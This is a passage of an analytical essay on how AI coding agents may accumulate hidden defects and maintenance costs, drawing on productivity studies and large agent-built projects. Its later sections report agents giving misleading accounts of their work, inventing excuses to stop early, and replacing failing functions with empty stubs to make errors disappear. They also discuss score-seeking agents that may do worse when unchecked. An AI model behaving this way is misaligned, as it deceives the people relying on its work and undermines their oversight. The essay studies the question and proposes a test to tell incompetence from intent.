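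These results also limit how far the worked example applies. If every pull request made the next one take 2% more effort across the whole company, a developer making 44 pull requests a month would need 5.7 times as much effort for each one after two months, but nothing like that happened. Either the increase per pull request is far below 2%, or the extra effort is confined to the code that the change touched. The company had 364 active codebases, so messy code in one would not necessarily have slowed work in the others.

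But the study doesn't isolate quality. A merge rate also depends on how strict reviewers are, and these reviewers were looking at less of the code. Developers undo a change when it breaks something obvious, but seldom because it will be hard to extend later. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

Two of their other results could point to hidden problems. AI increased output by about 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Old code may be harder for agents to change, but its older technology could also explain the difference. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or newly introduced by AI.

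*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that the gains from AI tools were smaller for finished software than for code. With all three generations of tools combined, developers recorded 180% more changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The figure for releases excludes agents that work unattended, because they can't publish releases.

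The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. With the values they estimated, the standard form of such a model is:

output = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here x is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage and h is human effort, both relative to their starting levels of 1. If x grows without limit and h stays at 1, the first term vanishes and output approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. Demirer and colleagues fitted these values to data on autocomplete tools and call the model highly stylised, so the existence of a ceiling matters more than its exact value.

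Some of the human effort in the later stages goes into finding and fixing poor work, which is the part relevant here. The rest goes into deciding what to release, polishing it and finding users. Demirer, quoted in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, attributes some of the delay to technical tasks that AI does badly and people have to finish. The study doesn't separate these causes.

App store data doesn't settle the question either. The number of new iPhone apps rose sharply in 2025, but total use of new apps didn't. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover more.

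### Why the share could be small

The later columns of the table don't apply to a lot of code. If someone asks an agent for a program to rename a folder of photos, runs it once and deletes it, the program's structure doesn't matter. Agents probably increase the proportion of such code, because they make it worthwhile to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public changes credited to AI tools in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, but doesn't establish how much usable software those changes produced.

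Quick rewrites could also stop the extra work from building up. In the example where each change takes 2% more work than the last, suppose an agent restores the code to its original condition after 25 changes. Two runs of 25 changes take 64 units of work in total, compared with 85 for one run of 50. The clean-up saves work overall if it takes less than about 20 units, and agents may need much less. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from the Bun port that a program like Bun could probably be moved to any language in a week or two.

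However, translating a program doesn't require redesigning it. Sumner deliberately kept Bun's structure, so the Rust version would have inherited any flaws in it. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language, reviewed the C compiler's code. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner expects AI to take over rewrites and translation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

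Better models may also make old code cheaper to change. Suppose the price of a given piece of work halved every year, while each change to a project made the next one 2% more expensive. At 35 changes a year, the two effects would cancel, because 1.02³⁵ is about 2, and the project's bills would stay flat. But a tidy project's bills would halve, so the mess would still cost the owner money. That cost would shrink only if better models also coped better with messy code. Borg and colleagues' results with Claude suggest that they might, but are too imprecise to show it.

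Some direct evidence suggests that agents' changes don't cause unusual numbers of bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at which change came immediately before each human bug fix in the same file. All three agents it examined had made that change less often than their share of the project's changes would predict. Developers also undid Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human ones, though results varied between agents. The bug-fix comparison would miss a bug that surfaced only after several other people had edited the file, so it is weak evidence about damage that emerges slowly.

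### Why the share could be large

In a long task, many of the "later changes" happen before the agent has finished. An agent that takes 50 steps before anyone looks at its work has to build the last 40 on whatever it decided in the first 10. Longer tasks therefore give the harm from poor early decisions more time to grow. This seems to have happened to the C compiler near the end of its development, although it had excellent tests.

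Mistakes about what the requester wanted can build up in the same way. Suppose the shop asks an agent for a complete sales system. The agent decides early that every email address is a separate customer, and builds orders, discounts and invoices around that. Later the owner asks for one newsletter, and one discount, per household. If the owner had seen the system at the third step, the agent would have had to change one part, but by the 50th step it may have to change ten, along with all the tests that treat two people in one household as two customers.

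Other faults, like the limit on file names in Bun, surface only after people have accepted the work, and may take longer to surface if fewer people read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development and found that pull requests with visible AI use were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests it came from a few people who submit a great deal of AI-written code rather than from a general habit of accepting such code without review. Reviewers were also writing fewer comments per thousand lines.

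Some faults cause losses far larger than the cost of repairing them. If a task saves $20,000 of labour but carries a 1% chance of a million-dollar loss, the expected loss is $10,000, or half the saving. A few unlikely faults can therefore matter more than all the untidy code in a project. For the same reason, average merge rates and repair times are a poor guide to risk.

### When results are hard to check

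Some researchers worry more about agents doing bad work that nobody notices than about untidy code. They argue that because developers train and select agents partly by results they can check, an agent gains little from getting hard-to-check qualities right and can gain by making the work look finished. People then accept the work and build on it, and they may find the fault much later or never.

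*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, supports this with Ryan Greenblatt's own experience. He reports that on very hard tasks, AI systems' accounts of their own work are often extremely misleading. Sometimes a system gets a key point wrong, apparently because another AI's output misled it. He has also seen systems invent nonsensical excuses for stopping early. Most of this comes from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He has heard from others that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is also less competent at tasks that are vague or hard to check.

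*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience and doesn't count how often these things happened, and both models are now several generations old. But an employee of an AI company who sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" replied on LessWrong and objected to its tone, not to any particular claim.

The problem could be worst on tasks that even careful people judge badly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its examples come from research into whether an advanced AI is safe, such as deciding which lines of research to pursue. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all make the same mistake.

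Most software is easier to judge than that, because many of its faults eventually show up. A team can find out whether a design was hard to extend by trying to extend it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, and that the difficulty is mostly the volume. But people don't always do that review. By April 2026, about a third of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied had no human review. AI reviewers covered most of these, but even the best reviewer in Shen and colleagues' experiment accepted 45% of faulty patches.

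### Incompetence or intent?

Bad work can come from an agent that can't do better, or from one that could but is aiming at something else, such as a high score. A single bad patch looks much the same in both cases. Incompetence should become less common as models improve, but an agent with the wrong aim may only get better at hiding it.

The two explanations predict different patterns. An incompetent agent should make mistakes whether or not anyone will check, including ones that lower its own score. An agent aiming for a high score should do worse where it expects no one to check, and its mistakes should tend to make the work look more complete than it is.

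Much of the evidence from the two large projects points to incompetence. New features in the C compiler broke old ones, but the breakage showed up as failed tests, so the agents gained nothing from it. Most of the regressions in Bun were the kind of slip a human translator would make. The agent that set the wrong block size was careless but didn't hide it, since it left a comment marking the number as a placeholder.

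Other behaviour is harder to classify. When Sumner asked for all the parts of Bun to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. They may have taken the instruction literally, or they may have done whatever made the errors go away. A new rule required reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and this stopped the behaviour within a few hours. Such a quick change suggests that the agents could have done better all along, as does the effect of the "anti-slop" prompt in SlopCodeBench. But both instructions also made it clearer to the agents what people wanted, so neither result shows that they had been cutting corners on purpose.

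The excuses Greenblatt describes come closest to evidence of intent, but he finds it hard to tell whether the systems believe them. Researchers also disagree about how much models pursue scores in everyday use. In the LessWrong discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side argues that a model that cared only about its score would be far more annoying and less useful than the ones people work with. The other side says its experience is closer to Greenblatt's.

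An experiment could do more to settle this than an exchange of experiences. Researchers could give agents the same task and the same written standards for design and readability, but tell only half of them that someone will check the result against those standards. If the agents were merely incompetent, both halves should do about equally well. If the half that expected a check did much better, the other half must have been able to meet the standards but did not. People also work harder when they expect an inspection, so even that result would not prove that an agent meant to deceive anyone.
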